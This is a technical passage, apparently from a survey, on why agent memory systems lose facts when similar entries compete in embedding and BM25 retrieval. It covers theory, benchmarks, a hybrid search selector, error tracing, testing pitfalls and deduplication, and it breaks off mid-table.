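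The second step lets the store grow. If the region's share is μ, and Λ is the number of entries that one expects to have arrived so far, the probability that none of them has landed in the region is

R = e^(−μΛ).

This is almost the opening calculation with k = 1. With μ = 0.02 and 50 arrivals, R is e^(−1) ≈ 0.37, close to the 0.364 in the first row of the table. As Λ grows without limit, R falls to zero. If new entries arrive more and more slowly, each memory fades along a stretched exponential curve. The average over many memories, some in crowded regions and some in empty ones, can follow a power law, with accuracy proportional to t^(−b) after time t. Human forgetting has roughly this shape, with b near 0.5.

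Another theorem concerns false memories. In one experiment, people study words such as "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream", and about 55% of the time they later claim to have seen "sleep", which was not on the list. Ray Barman and colleagues suppose that the embedding of such an unstudied word, called a lure, is close to a weighted average of the studied words' embeddings. Because scores are inner products, averaging embeddings averages their scores with the same weights. If three studied words score 0.86, 0.88 and 0.90, a lure at their exact unweighted average scores 0.88, so no threshold can accept all three words and reject the lure. If every studied word clears the threshold by at least m, and the lure lies within a distance δ of some weighted average, the lure clears the threshold by at least m − δ.

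The theorem applies more narrowly to agents than the word "memory" suggests. A search returns only saved entries, so it would never return "sleep". The theorem matters for a system that uses a similarity threshold to decide whether it already has a piece of information, for example before it saves a new fact.

### Five memories under test

Ray Barman and colleagues tested five kinds of memory. Two search by embedding, and one of these is a graph that also spreads scores along links between similar entries. Two use Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model from 2024, one with the facts in its prompt and the other with facts already in its weights. The fifth finds 50 entries with BM25 keyword search, and Qwen2.5-7B then re-ranks them.

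| Memory | Effect of competitors | Lures accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Vector database | b = 0.440 | 58% |
| Graph | b = 0.478 | 21% |
| Facts in the prompt | Near-perfect below 100 competitors, near zero above 200 | 0% |
| Facts in the weights | 100% correct with under 50 similar facts, 11% with over 1,000 | 0% |
| BM25 and re-ranking | b = 0 | 0% |

A b of 0.44 means that accuracy drops by 26% each time a memory's age doubles. For the vector database, b was below 0.01 without competitors and 0.440 with 10,000 competitors. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Ray Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026) found similar values in an earlier experiment, 0.009 and 0.460, and concluded that competition, not time, causes forgetting.

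The test can't fully support that conclusion, because without competitors almost nothing can push the target out of first place. Time did have an effect once competitors were present, because the test multiplied each cosine by (1 + 0.2t)^(−0.5), where t is the entry's age in days. At 30 days this factor is 0.38, so an old entry that matched the query perfectly would lose to a new one with a cosine of 0.4. The queries also contained random noise that grew with the target's age. Ordinary cosine search has neither the age penalty nor the noise. Ray Barman and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the value 0.2 to reproduce their earlier result, so the match with human forgetting comes partly from that choice.

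The size of b depends heavily on such choices. In one part of the earlier paper, b stayed below 0.004 when embeddings kept 256 or more dimensions, whatever the number of competitors. The later paper reports a b of 0.831 for a full 1,024-dimensional model with 5,000 competitors, and 0.308 when those embeddings are padded with zeros to 4,096 dimensions. The zeros cannot change the cosine between any two stored entries, so b probably fell because some of the noise in the query landed on the empty coordinates, where it did no harm.

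In the lure test, the vector database accepted 14 of 24 lures at a threshold that rejected all unrelated words. Ray Barman and colleagues report that all 24 lures met the theorem's condition. Under that condition, a lure should pass if all its studied words pass with enough margin, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover the ten lures that failed at this threshold. The language models rejected all the lures because they could check the list of words in their prompt.

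BM25's apparent immunity to interference in Ray Barman and colleagues' tests is doubtful. The embedding searches used noisy queries, but the paper describes nothing comparable for BM25. When competitors use the same words as the target, as in Ding and colleagues' test with competing values for one slot, BM25 fails more often than dense retrieval. Ray Barman and colleagues argue that BM25 avoids interference by giving up search by meaning, citing the fact that its results agreed with those of cosine search for only 15.5% of queries. But agreement with cosine search doesn't measure usefulness, because BM25 may be right where the two differ.

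Forcing all the vectors to be at right angles removed the interference but also destroyed the information about meaning, and accuracy at finding the nearest neighbour fell to 0%. Compressing the store into clusters was a less drastic tradeoff between interference and accuracy. With 50 clusters, b was 0.432 and accuracy was 98.8%. With 2,500 clusters, b was 0.163 and accuracy was 92.8%.

### How inevitable is it?

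The retention theorem follows from its assumptions, but an agent might not satisfy them. The theorem assumes that the region around the question stays fixed, and it counts a single competitor inside that region as a loss. If an agent retrieves three entries (k = 3), three competitors are needed to push out the target, which delays the loss without preventing it. The theorem also counts a second copy of the right answer as a competitor, though that copy would do the user no harm.

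The theorem also assumes that entries keep arriving in the region and never leave it. A system that deletes or replaces old addresses can keep the number of competitors steady while the rest of the store grows. A filter has a similar effect. If the system first selects only entries about the user's sister, the entry giving Marta Alves's address in Braga is excluded before ranking begins. Ray Barman and colleagues accept that filters and re-ranking can change a system's behaviour a great deal, but regard them as ways of managing interference rather than escaping it.

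More specific questions can also reduce competition. "Where did my sister Marta move in May?" should land closer to the Porto entry than "Where does Marta live?" does, which shrinks the region that competitors can occupy. Ray Barman and colleagues estimate a local dimension of about 10 for one embedding model. If the region's share of entries is proportional to r^10, where r is the distance between question and target, reducing r by 21% cuts the share to about a tenth. The store could then grow tenfold without changing the target's chance of being retrieved. By the same formula, a question slightly further from its target than usual has many more competitors.

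The local dimension is hard to determine. The earlier paper measured about 16 effective dimensions for this model after simplifying its embeddings. The later one gives 158 when measured across the whole collection and 10.6 when measured in small neighbourhoods. The researchers reasonably prefer 10.6, because competition takes place among neighbours. Even so, as they acknowledge, the theorem shows only that forgetting happens eventually, and they treat the rate as an engineering question.

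### Rare topics beside common ones

Crowding need not affect all of a user's questions equally. Ashrafi and Roth (2026), in *The Crowded Embedding Space*, a theoretical study from Oracle AI, consider a store in which documents on a popular topic surround a few on a rarer one. Their formula for the chance that the target comes first is another version of the same exponential,

P = e^(−λV),

where λ is the number of documents per unit of volume around the question, and V is the volume of the ball that reaches from the question to its target.

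They then let the search return a shortlist of L documents, which a second model re-ranks. The critical number of popular documents is N_c = L / I, where I is the share of them that falls inside the ball for a rare question. They use the smallest such share among the rare questions so that the result holds for all of them. If one popular document in 1,000 falls inside the ball and L is 20, N_c is 20,000. With 10,000 popular documents, about ten are closer than the target, and the target makes the shortlist 99.7% of the time. That falls to 47% with 20,000 popular documents and 0.02% with 40,000. A longer shortlist delays the decline but makes it more abrupt.

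Ashrafi and Roth tested this on four collections by adding increasing numbers of documents that resembled a small fixed group. For 100 pairs of duplicate questions from Quora, the search nearly always ranked the duplicate first until the store held about 25,000 other questions. With 200,000, it did so less than 60% of the time. For 50 film noir plots, the nearest neighbour was another noir plot less than 20% of the time with only 2,000 plots of ordinary crime, action and thriller films in the store. Some of the neighbours labelled as other genres may have been good matches. The Quora decline is also more gradual than the sudden collapse the paper emphasises, as the formula predicts for a search that returns a single result.

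On a collection of newsgroup posts, a re-ranker that read the question together with each post stopped improving or got worse beyond about 100 candidates, because the additional posts were so similar to the right ones. A perfect re-ranker would have gained from longer shortlists.

The second half of the paper studies systems that keep adjusting document embeddings in response to users' queries. In a simulation where 98% of queries were about ordinary crime films, retrieval of noir plots stayed above 80% for 1,500 steps, then fell below 10% within the next 500. Only the first half of the paper applies to a memory store that computes each entry's embedding once and never changes it. That half suggests that an agent is most likely to lose facts that its user mentioned once, on a subject close to one they discuss every day. Ashrafi and Roth propose filtering by topic before the search but do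 not test it.

### Is there enough room in the space?

Longer vectors might reduce crowding. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) calculate the fewest dimensions an embedding needs for a search to be able to return every possible set of k entries from a store of n. They require each wanted entry to outscore each unwanted one by at least 2γ, so that small errors do not change the result.

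The proof counts how many query vectors fit into the space. Two questions that call for different sets must have vectors at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around all these vectors therefore do not overlap, and together they fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. Comparing volumes in d dimensions gives C(n, k) × γ^d ≤ (1 + γ)^d, and so

d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ).

With γ = 0.1, the formula gives a minimum of 33 dimensions for returning any 10 of 10,000 entries, and 3,296 for returning any 1,000 of a million. The minimum for a single target among 10,000 entries is only four. Embeddings with 1,500 dimensions are far above the minimum for most queries an agent would send to its memory.

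In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) show that the number of dimensions that suffices is not much larger than the formula's minimum. If any positive margin will do, 2k + 1 dimensions are enough for a store of any size. The best possible margin requires a number of dimensions proportional to k × ln(n/k), which grows very slowly with the store. They also explain a more pessimistic result from Weller and colleagues, who adjusted vectors directly to fit all pairs of documents and needed steadily more dimensions as the number of documents grew. With a different training objective, Bangachev and colleagues needed close to the theoretical minimum of five dimensions, almost regardless of the number of documents.

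Embedding models can fail even on easy questions. Weller and colleagues built a test called LIMIT from 50,000 short profiles of people and what they like, with 1,000 questions such as "Who likes apples?", each answered by two profiles. The best embedding models struggled to get 20% of the right profiles into the top 100, while BM25 was almost perfect. When they replaced the things people like with synonyms in a smaller version with 46 profiles, BM25's score dropped by 89% and that of one leading embedding model by 39%. Their experiment showed that 12 dimensions are enough to represent all the answers in that version, but models with up to 4,096 dimensions could not solve it. A language model that read all 46 profiles at once answered every question correctly.

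The trouble seems to arise when the model turns the question into a vector. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) kept the stored vectors fixed and, for each question in 20 datasets, calculated a query vector that ranked the right documents as high as possible. Searches with these vectors found more than 95% of the right documents on nearly all the datasets, while searches with the embedding models' own query vectors rarely found more than 50%. After additional training, one model answered all of its practice questions on LIMIT but found only 6.8% of the right profiles for new questions.

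The calculated vectors were found using the correct answers, so they show what the stored vectors allow, not what a model could learn. With a single target, such as "Marta moved to Porto in May", a query vector identical to the stored one has a cosine of 1 with it and always ranks it first, but the embedding model does not produce that vector from "Where does Marta live?". Wikum and colleagues also construct an artificial task in which a small network could embed every question perfectly, but a broad class of training methods would need exponentially many steps to find that network. They caution that real retrieval tasks may look nothing like this one, and that better training than theirs might narrow the gap.

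Part of the difficulty comes from representing a whole text with one vector. A ColBERT-style model, which uses several vectors per text, found 99.8% of the right profiles for new LIMIT questions after the same kind of training. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) prove that for some collections, a single vector per text would have to be exponentially long to rank all relevant texts above the others, while several vectors per text can do it at a manageable size.

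## Testing a memory system for interference

The geometry of embeddings explains why similar entries compete, but finding the rate at which a particular agent loses facts requires an experiment that varies only the competing entries.

### The procedure

The tester picks a question, a target entry and a right answer, and keeps all three fixed. In Marta's case these are "Where does Marta live?", "Marta moved to Porto in May" and "Porto". The tester asks the question with a small store, adds entries of one kind, and asks again. Ding and colleagues use four kinds:

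- neutral entries, which match the others in length and phrasing but don't affect the answer ("Marta took up yoga in May")
- unrelated entries about other people or properties ("Tomás prefers window seats")
- repeated history, which restates the old value ("Marta is living in Lisbon")
- same-slot conflict, which gives the slot a competing value ("Marta lives in Coimbra").

Eight repeats also make the store eight entries larger, so the tester compares their effect with that of eight unrelated entries to separate the effect of the relation from that of size. Running each kind with 0, 2, 4 and 8 additions shows whether the harm grows as more entries are added. For every run, the tester records which entries the search returned, in what order, and whether the answer was right. The labels that mark targets and competitors must stay hidden from both the search program and the answering model.

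Besides target recall at k, two measures summarise the search results. Co-exposure is the share of cases in which the search returns both the target and at least one competitor. Preference ordering is the share of cases in which it returns the target and ranks no competitor above it.

With dense retrieval and k = 3, Marta's case scores 0 on all three measures. With k = 5, it would score 1 on both recall and co-exposure but still 0 on preference ordering, because Porto ranked below every competitor.

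### Search failures and reading failures

Let T mean that the search returned the target, and A that the answer was right. A right answer comes either with the target or without it, so

P(A) = P(T) × P(A | T) + P(not T) × P(A | not T).

If no answer can count as right when the target is missing, the last term is zero, which leaves the product that Ding and colleagues use. This product is exact under their scoring rule but only approximate under ordinary scoring, because the model may guess correctly, know the answer from its training, or read it in another entry that the tester forgot to label as a target.

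Testing the model without memories shows how much correct answers given when the target is missing add to P(A). Yuan, Su and Yao (2026), in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, had the model answer each question a second time with no memories in the prompt. Wang (2026), in *MemDelta*, did the same with 500 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark about long chat histories. GPT-4o-mini got 2.2% right with no history and 3.2% with randomly chosen excerpts. If the target is missing in 46% of cases, a success rate of 3.2% without it adds only 0.015 to P(A). With yes-or-no questions, where a guess is right half the time, guessing in those cases would add 0.23.

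Yuan and colleagues also sorted the wrong answers to 1,540 LoCoMo questions by cause, using nine combinations of storage and search. Across the combinations, search failures affected 11% to 46% of all questions, while failures to use a relevant memory that the search had returned affected 4% to 8%. However, the search failures include cases where the system never stored the fact in enough detail for any search to find it.

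### What eight added entries do

The model DeepSeek-v4-pro answered Ding and colleagues' 50 travel-planning cases using only the text of the three returned entries, with an instruction to follow the latest lasting update if they conflicted. It adopted the new preference in 84% of cases when no entries were added. The table gives the results with eight added entries.

| Search | Added entries | Target returned (of 50) | Right answers (of 50) | Right when target returned | Change in adoption |
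|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | Neutral | 50 | 42 | 84% | 0 |
| Lexical | Unrelated | 50 | 41 | 82% | −0.02 |
| Lexical | Repeated history | 33 | 25 | 76% | −0.34 |
| Lexical | Same-slot conflict | 17 | 17 | 100% | −0.50 |
| Dense | Neutral | 46 | 40 | 87% | −0.04 |
| Dense | Unrelated | 41 | 33 | 80% | −0.18 |
| Dense | Repeated history | 24 | 19 | 79% | −0.46 |
| Dense | Same-slot conflict | 27 | 20 | 74% | −0.44 |

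The relation between the entries affected adoption far more than their number did. Under lexical retrieval, eight repeats lowered adoption by 0.32 more than eight unrelated entries did (95% interval 0.20 to 0.46). Under dense retrieval, the difference was 0.28 (0.10 to 0.46).

Under lexical retrieval, adoption fell from 0.84 to 0.50 with two repeats and stayed there with four and eight. Under dense retrieval, it fell to 0.58 with two, 0.40 with four and 0.38 with eight. The results have only three places, so a few entries can fill them, and any further ones have little left to displace.

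Growth alone had a much smaller effect. In a separate test, Ding and colleagues enlarged the travel stores from 3 entries to 135 without targeting the slot in question. Adoption barely changed under lexical retrieval, from 0.52 to 0.53. Under dense retrieval it fell from 0.50 to 0.38, with a low of 0.31 at 90 entries. The starting scores are well below 0.84, so only changes within each test are comparable.

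The decomposition separates losses in the search from losses in the model. With repeated history and lexical retrieval, the search returned the target in 66% of cases and the model answered 75.8% of those correctly, so overall accuracy was 0.66 × 0.758 = 0.50. If the model had still answered 84% of those cases correctly, accuracy would have been 0.66 × 0.84 = 0.55. The search therefore accounts for about 0.29 of the 0.34 loss, and the model for about 0.05. By the same calculation, the search accounts for about 0.44 of the 0.46 loss under dense retrieval.

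This split is approximate, because the cases where the search finds the target may be easier than the rest, as the 100% in the table suggests. A tester can check for this by skipping the search and giving the model the target and its competitors in all 50 cases.

It is also safer to label each entry by the answer it would lead to. With eight repeats, lexical retrieval returned neither the target nor any labelled competitor in 17 of the 50 cases, and dense retrieval in 22. The entries returned in those cases were probably the repeats, which Ding and colleagues seem to have labelled as background rather than as competitors. Anyone who looked only at the competitor counts would conclude that competition played no part.

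A system that always preferred the newest entry would do very well on all these questions, so Ding and colleagues ran a mirrored test, in which the newer entry described a one-time exception and the question asked for the usual preference. For example, "Marta is staying in Faro this week" should not change her home city. The model kept the usual preference in 92% of cases when no entries were added. Adding repeated history did not change that rate, as expected, because the repeats support the right answer in this test. Adding conflicting entries lowered it to 54% under dense retrieval.

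The wording of an entry also affects whether the model accepts it. Under lexical retrieval, the model accepted a planted false entry in 2% of cases when the entry was merely recent and in 26% when it was phrased as an authoritative correction.

### Other embedding models and other datasets

Ding and colleagues repeated the search part of the travel test with three more embedding models that each produce vectors of 4,096 numbers. The table shows how much target recall at 3 fell when they added eight entries.

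| Embedding model | Neutral | Unrelated | Repeated history | Same-slot conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B (main test) | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| E5-Mistral-7B | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Linq-Embed-Mistral | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.42 |

Repeated entries and conflicting entries both reduced every embedding model's performance more than unrelated entries did. Which of the two did more harm depended on the model, and repeated entries reduced performance three times as much for E5 as for Linq. A developer therefore can't infer the size of the effect from a test of a different embedding model.

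The results from four other datasets are harder to reconcile with the travel test. For each dataset, Ding and colleagues took 46 to 50 cases where a fact about a user had changed, such as a favourite author (from Leo Tolstoy to Astrid Lindgren) or a mortgage pre-approval (from $350,000 to $400,000). They let old values for the same slot accumulate until the store held 135 entries.

| Dataset | Loss under lexical retrieval | Loss under dense retrieval |
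|---|---|---|
| PERMA | 0.72 | 0.04 |
| LongMemEval | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| HorizonBench | 0.94 | 0.12 |
| MEME Tracking | 0.86 | 0.12 |

Eight conflicting entries lowered dense retrieval's score by 0.44 in the travel test, but well over a hundred lowered it by at most 0.12 in this one. The number of entries can't explain the difference, and neither can the embedding model, which was the same in both tests.

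The wording of the memories may explain why the travel test and the other datasets gave different results. A travel preference can combine a room type, a rating and a price for one traveller on one day, so a new preference and a competing one may differ only in details that barely change the embedding. An update about a favourite author may contain a word such as "now", which could bring its embedding closer to that of a question about the present. The competing memories also differed, because the travel test added conflicting values while the other datasets accumulated former ones.

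Differences in scoring are another possible cause. In the travel test, an answer counted as wrong whenever the target was missing, but in the other datasets only the value counted, so a model could be right without the target. Scoring can't be the whole explanation, because lexical retrieval lost 0.72 or more under that lenient rule. Running the eight-entry test on the other datasets would help show whether the texts or the type of competitor made the difference, but Ding and colleagues did not do this.

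### Why BM25 fails here

Lexical retrieval does badly in these tests because the question's words appear in both the target and its competitors. "Marta lives in Lisbon" and "Marta lives in Porto" get the same BM25 score for "Where does Marta live?". Ding and colleagues' program breaks such ties in favour of the entry saved first, which is usually outdated if the fact has changed.

The software can add a distortion of its own. A common version of BM25 computes a word's weight as

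idf = ln((N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)),

where N is the number of entries and n is the number that contain the word. As the Stanford NLP Group explains in its online textbook on information retrieval, the weight becomes negative when more than half of the texts contain the word. A match then lowers an entry's score.

In the store of six entries about people called Marta, four entries contain a form of "live" and all six contain "Marta", so the formula gives "live" a weight of −0.59 and "Marta" a weight of −2.56. The Porto entry, which came last with the always-positive version of BM25 used earlier, would now come first with a score of −0.94, ahead of the Marta Alves entry at −1.07. It would rank first only because it is fairly long and matches few of the question's words.

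Ding and colleagues note that their baseline and their own later program treat words such as "live" differently. Some of the measured loss may therefore come from testing a store in which most entries are about one slot. In a store of thousands, few entries would contain "live", and its weight would be positive. But if two entries contain the same words from the question, no choice of weights can separate them.

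This also helps explain BM25's apparent immunity in Ray Barman and colleagues' tests, where the competitors were related to the target in meaning.

### A selector that mixes the two searches

Lexical and dense retrieval fail in different cases, so Ding and colleagues trained a small program to choose the mixture for each question. It takes a weighted average of the rescaled scores, as in hybrid retrieval:

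score = α × lexical + (1 − α) × dense,

where α is 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The selector is a random forest, a collection of 300 decision trees that vote. It bases its choice on 18 signals that are available in normal use, such as how far the two searches agree on the top three, how large the gap is between the best scores, and how many entries are near-duplicates. In training, it learned to predict the α that had worked best in each case.

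Ding and colleagues trained one version of the selector on ordinary cases only and another on the same cases plus some with conflicting entries. They compared the two on new cases from the same dataset, in which a valid update competed with conflicting entries. Each cell gives the result first without the extra training, then with it.

| Dataset | Target recall at 3 | Right answers | Preference ordering |
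|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 0.53 → 0.99 | 0.39 → 0.69 | 0.11 → 0.26 |
| PERMA | 0.49 → 0.93 | 0.39 → 0.83 | 0.29 → 0.30 |
| LongMemEval | 0.89 → 1.00 | 0.89 → 1.00 | 0.07 → 0.07 |
| HorizonBench | 0.51 → 0.93 | 0.51 → 0.93 | 0.00 → 0.01 |
| MEME Tracking | 0.31 → 0.93 | 0.31 → 0.93 | 0.24 → 0.60 |

The extra training brought the target into the results without removing its competitors. Co-exposure equals recall in every dataset, so whenever the search returned the target, it also returned a competitor, usually ranked higher. The answering model chose between them well on four datasets, but in the travel test it answered only 69% of cases correctly, although the search returned the target in 99%.

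The gains are also measured against a weak baseline, a selector that had not been trained on conflicting entries. The extra training cut the average weight given to lexical scores from 0.78 to 0.17 on HorizonBench and from 0.77 to 0.29 on PERMA. A developer might get much of the benefit on those two datasets just by switching to dense retrieval.

The selector did not transfer between embedding models. With Qwen3, the model it was trained on, it raised preference ordering by 0.144 over a fixed mixture with α = 0.25. Applied unchanged to E5, NV-Embed and Linq, it lowered preference ordering by 0.009, 0.003 and 0.053, respectively. Retraining raised preference ordering by 0.150 for E5, but by only 0.022 for NV-Embed and 0.003 for Linq. Anyone who changes the embedding model would have to retrain the selector, and preference ordering might still barely improve.

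### Tracing an error to its stage

A controlled test starts with a target memory known to be in the store. When an agent in ordinary use gives a wrong answer, the cause may be an earlier step that failed to save the fact or overwrote it. *MemTrace* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding that step.

One method adds tracing commands to the memory system's code, so that each run produces a graph of its operations and the data passed between them. When an answer is wrong, the method looks for the earliest decisive faulty operation. This operation went wrong although everything upstream of it was correct, and correcting it would have led to the right answer if all later steps had worked perfectly.

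Suppose the system saves "Marta moved in May" and drops the city. The search returns that entry, and the model answers "Lisbon" from an older one. The decisive error is in extraction, because the new city was never saved. Deng and colleagues distinguish errors of extraction, update, deletion, retrieval and response. It would be a retrieval error if similar entries crowded the target out of the search results, and a response error if the target was in the prompt but the model passed over it.

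MemTrace looks for the fault by first searching the original messages, using the question and the right answer together as the query. This usually finds the message that contained the fact. A language model then follows the fact through the graph, checking the earliest operations first, until it finds one that lost or changed the fact. MemTrace never reruns the system with the fault repaired, because that could mean replaying hundreds of later steps.

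Deng and colleagues tested MemTrace on 160 failures from four memory systems. Members of their team had diagnosed each failure by hand. Using GPT-5.4, MemTrace named the right type of error in 54% of cases and the exact operation in 38%. A variant that searches the operations by keyword instead of following the graph scored 54% and 46% on the same two measures, and a model that read the log as one long text scored 52% and 19%. The task is also hard for people, and pairs of annotators disagreed on 3% to 46% of the cases they shared.

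Even these imperfect diagnoses helped with repairs. Deng and colleagues had a language model rewrite Mem0's prompts over three rounds, changing only those involved in the faulty operation. Mem0's score on LoCoMo conversations not used in the rewriting rose from 59.1% to 66.7%. When the rewriting model saw only the final answering step and had to revise all three prompts, the score fell to 44.7%, though the model had little information to guide its revisions in that comparison.

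MemTrace identifies the stage at which a failure occurred but not whether similar entries caused it. A retrieval error may come from similar entries crowding out the right one, or from a question phrased very differently from its answer. To find out which, a developer can remove the suspected competitors from a copy of the store and ask the question again.

### Mistakes that make a test misleading

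The most common mistake is to score only the final answers. In *Beyond Downstream QA*, Toma, de Kernier and colleagues (2026) gave a typical memory system documents generated from 30 known histories of changing facts. They checked the contents of the store after each document and asked questions at the end. The store contained 61% of the expected facts on average, while the answers scored 49%. In about one history in five, the system passed one of the two checks and failed the other.

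Toma and colleagues designed one group of histories so that a capable model would give right answers from a faulty store. Instead, the store scored 82% and the answers 55%. In this system, at least, answer scores understated the quality of storage more often than they overstated it.

Checking which entry the search returned can also mislead if the system rewrites its entries. *StaleBench* (2026) tested LangMem, LangChain's long-term memory software, with a language model that merged successive facts into short biographies. One entry listed every team a motorcycle racer had ridden for from 2000 to 2021. By identifier, the returned entry was current for 80% of questions, but its text gave the current value alone for only 15% and mixed it with other values for another 72%. The answering model got 61% of questions right from these entries, compared with 83% from plainer entries written by a smaller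 model. The tester should therefore check the text as well as the identifier.

A test for interference needs to check every entry the store returns, not just the top one. In 94 of the 145 cases in which Deng and Sinchaisri's store exposed a fact about the wrong person, the correct fact ranked first.

Comparisons between systems are unreliable when several parts differ at once. On 88 LongMemEval questions, Wang found that Mem0 scored 72.7% and a plain search over the raw conversations scored 61.4%. Replacing the plain search's small embedding model with a larger one raised its score to 73.9%, which eliminated Mem0's apparent advantage. Changing the answering model can also reverse a result. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, putting the whole history in the prompt scored 14 points higher than searching it, but with Claude Sonnet, which often replied that the information wasn't there, it scored 31 points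 lower.

The scoring method can also change the outcome. *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026) describes an independent platform whose scores for Mem0 differed materially from the published ones because of the judging model, the token limit and the test software. The paper's own benchmark needs no judging model because it scores the retrieved entries before any model writes an answer. Counting the words an answer shares with a reference answer does not solve the problem, because it penalises correct answers that are worded differently. In the *LoCoMo* tests reported in *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026), however, this penalty moved the paper's example system only one place, from fourth to fifth of six.

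Some apparent memory failures are really errors in the benchmark or its grading. While collecting their 160 genuine failures, Deng and colleagues found another 70 apparent failures, 30% of the combined 230, that the memory system had not caused. In 67 of these, the reference answer was wrong or lacked support in the conversation. In the other 3, the judging model had rejected an acceptable answer.

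Finally, many test cases may amount to only a few independent ones. Ding and colleagues tested the selector on 70 cases per dataset, but each set of 70 came from ten scenarios, and variants of one scenario tend to succeed or fail together. They therefore calculated their margins of error by resampling whole scenarios. On the travel test, the selector's gain was 0.30, with a margin of error running from 0.13 to 0.49.

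## Handling repeated and near-duplicate entries

Near-duplicates repeat another entry in the same or almost the same words. They should be the easiest competitors to deal with, because removing one loses little or no information. If the assistant merges its three entries about Lisbon, a search with k = 3 returns Lisbon, Braga and Porto, so the answering model at least receives the right city. It is hard, though, to tell a repeat from a different fact stated in similar words.

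### Where repeats come from

Duplicate entries can build up when users repeat themselves. If a user mentions Lisbon in March, April and June, a model that extracts facts from each session may write a new entry each time.

Software also creates repeated entries. Some systems store a conversation's summary alongside its messages, and an import that runs twice indexes the same text under two identifiers. Systems that cut long documents into passages often let neighbouring passages overlap to keep sentences in context. *Reducing Redundancy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Through Chunk Filtering* (Berdyugina, Cohen and Rioual, 2026) also mentions headers, footers and legal notices that recur in many passages.

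Repeats can also arise during the search. A program that simply joins the results of a keyword search and an embedding search lists an entry twice if both found it. Schelpe (2026), in *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, cites a measurement in which the two kinds of search shared 32.4% of their top ten results. Reciprocal rank fusion avoids these repeats unless the same text has two identifiers.

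### What copies cost

A target with 50 independent competitors, each of which outscores it with probability 0.02, has a 0.92 chance of a place in the top three. If the store holds three identically scored copies of each competitor, a single competitor that outscores the target fills all three places. The target then gets in only if none of the 50 outscores it, so its chance falls to 0.98⁵⁰ = 0.36.

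Most of this loss comes from the larger number of entries, since 150 independent competitors would lower the chance to 0.42. The rest comes from copies outscoring the target together. Copies are not always worse than the same number of independent entries, as the earlier example with four groups of 50 copies showed. But deleting two of every three copies brings the chance back to 0.92 without losing any facts, whereas deleting 100 independent entries would lose 100 facts. If the copies stay, the search has to return seven entries instead of three to reach 0.92.

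Removing copies from the results helps only if other entries can take their places. A program that retrieves three entries and then removes repeats would be left with a single entry about Lisbon, so it has to fetch extra entries first. The system in *SLICE-Mem* (2026) fetches 19 entries when it needs three, drops those it has marked as redundant, and returns the best three of the rest. Fetching 19 would be enough in Marta's case, but not if the competing fact had 50 copies.

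### Exact matching

The simplest remedy is to compare hashes of the entries, as Mem0 does. This takes microseconds and needs no threshold. Many programs first convert the text to lower case and remove extra spaces, but the comparison still misses paraphrases.

Exact matching removes much more text from some collections than from others. Schelpe found that only 0.16% of the text was repeated in 22.2 million passages from standard retrieval benchmarks, which their makers had already cleaned. The figure was 24% in a small collection of Wikipedia revisions, successive versions of scientific papers, and forum answers. It reached 80% in 5,000 chatbot conversations, but that measures the repetition when a program resends the whole conversation with every message, so it doesn't mean that agents' memory stores are 80% repeats.

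Schelpe also tested whether removing copies changes the answers. Four language models answered 200 questions with all the retrieved passages and again without the copies, which cut the text by 72%. A panel of five models judged that between 2% and 3.5% of each model's answers differed materially. By that count, none of the four met the paper's criterion, a 95% upper limit below 5%. All four met it after Schelpe reviewed the flagged pairs and dismissed most of them as differences in wording or faulty questions. Schelpe works at a company that develops a deduplication engine, so an independent review would be more convincing. Even by the unreviewed figures, removing exact copies seems to rarely change an answer. The test doesn't show that removing them improves accuracy, because no other passages took their place.

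### Similarity thresholds

MinHash finds near-duplicate texts by estimating their Jaccard similarity. This is the number of words (or short runs of words or letters) that two texts share, divided by the number that occur in either. On 13,197 messages from chatbot users, Schelpe found that MinHash caught more duplicates than exact matching, 31.3% against 5.8%.

One way to detect repeats is to divide the number of words two entries share by the number of distinct words across both. "Marta lives in Lisbon" and "Marta lives in Lisbon, Portugal" share four of five words and score 0.8. Compared with the first entry, the paraphrase "Marta is living in Lisbon" shares three of six words and scores 0.5, while "Marta lives in Porto" shares three of five and scores 0.6. Any threshold low enough to catch the paraphrase would also treat the new city as a repeat.

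Embeddings are better at recognising paraphrases. The system in *ElephantBroker* (2026) compares each new fact with the closest stored entry and does not save the fact if their cosine similarity exceeds a threshold. *Cognis* (2026) instead describes a filter on search results that keeps only the highest-scoring memory among those more than 99% similar.

An embedding model represents "the meeting is at 9:30" and "the meeting is at 10:45" as near-duplicates, although they state different facts. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) reports that 13 embedding models averaged 0.54 accuracy on retrieval that depended on numerical details, where guessing would give 0.5. With four-digit whole numbers, they did no better than chance.

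This mistake is especially harmful when the filter runs before saving. If the store already holds the 9:30 entry, the filter treats the 10:45 entry as a repeat and discards it. Even a better search can't then find the right entry, as it could if the entry were in the store but crowded out.

No single similarity threshold suits all systems. *Selective Forgetting* (2026) set its threshold by testing mentions of the same things in varied wording and looking for the best balance between missed duplicates and wrong merges. *Cross-Attention Calibrated Deduplication for Retrieval-Augmented Generation System* (Le Huy, Nguyen and Dang, 2026) used pairs of passages built to share a known proportion of their content in different words. The average cosine similarity was 0.89 when the passages shared all their content and 0.86 when they shared 90%. A threshold of 0.99 would therefore miss a complete paraphrase,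 while 0.85 would delete a passage in which a tenth of the content was new.

Le Huy and colleagues also compared five filters on 2,067 passages and 10,570 questions, averaging the results over 18 ways of splitting the text. The cross-encoder in the last row, a model that reads two texts together, compares each new piece with its five nearest neighbours. The majority result of those five comparisons determines whether the piece is kept.

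| Filter | What it compares | Text pieces removed | Recall |
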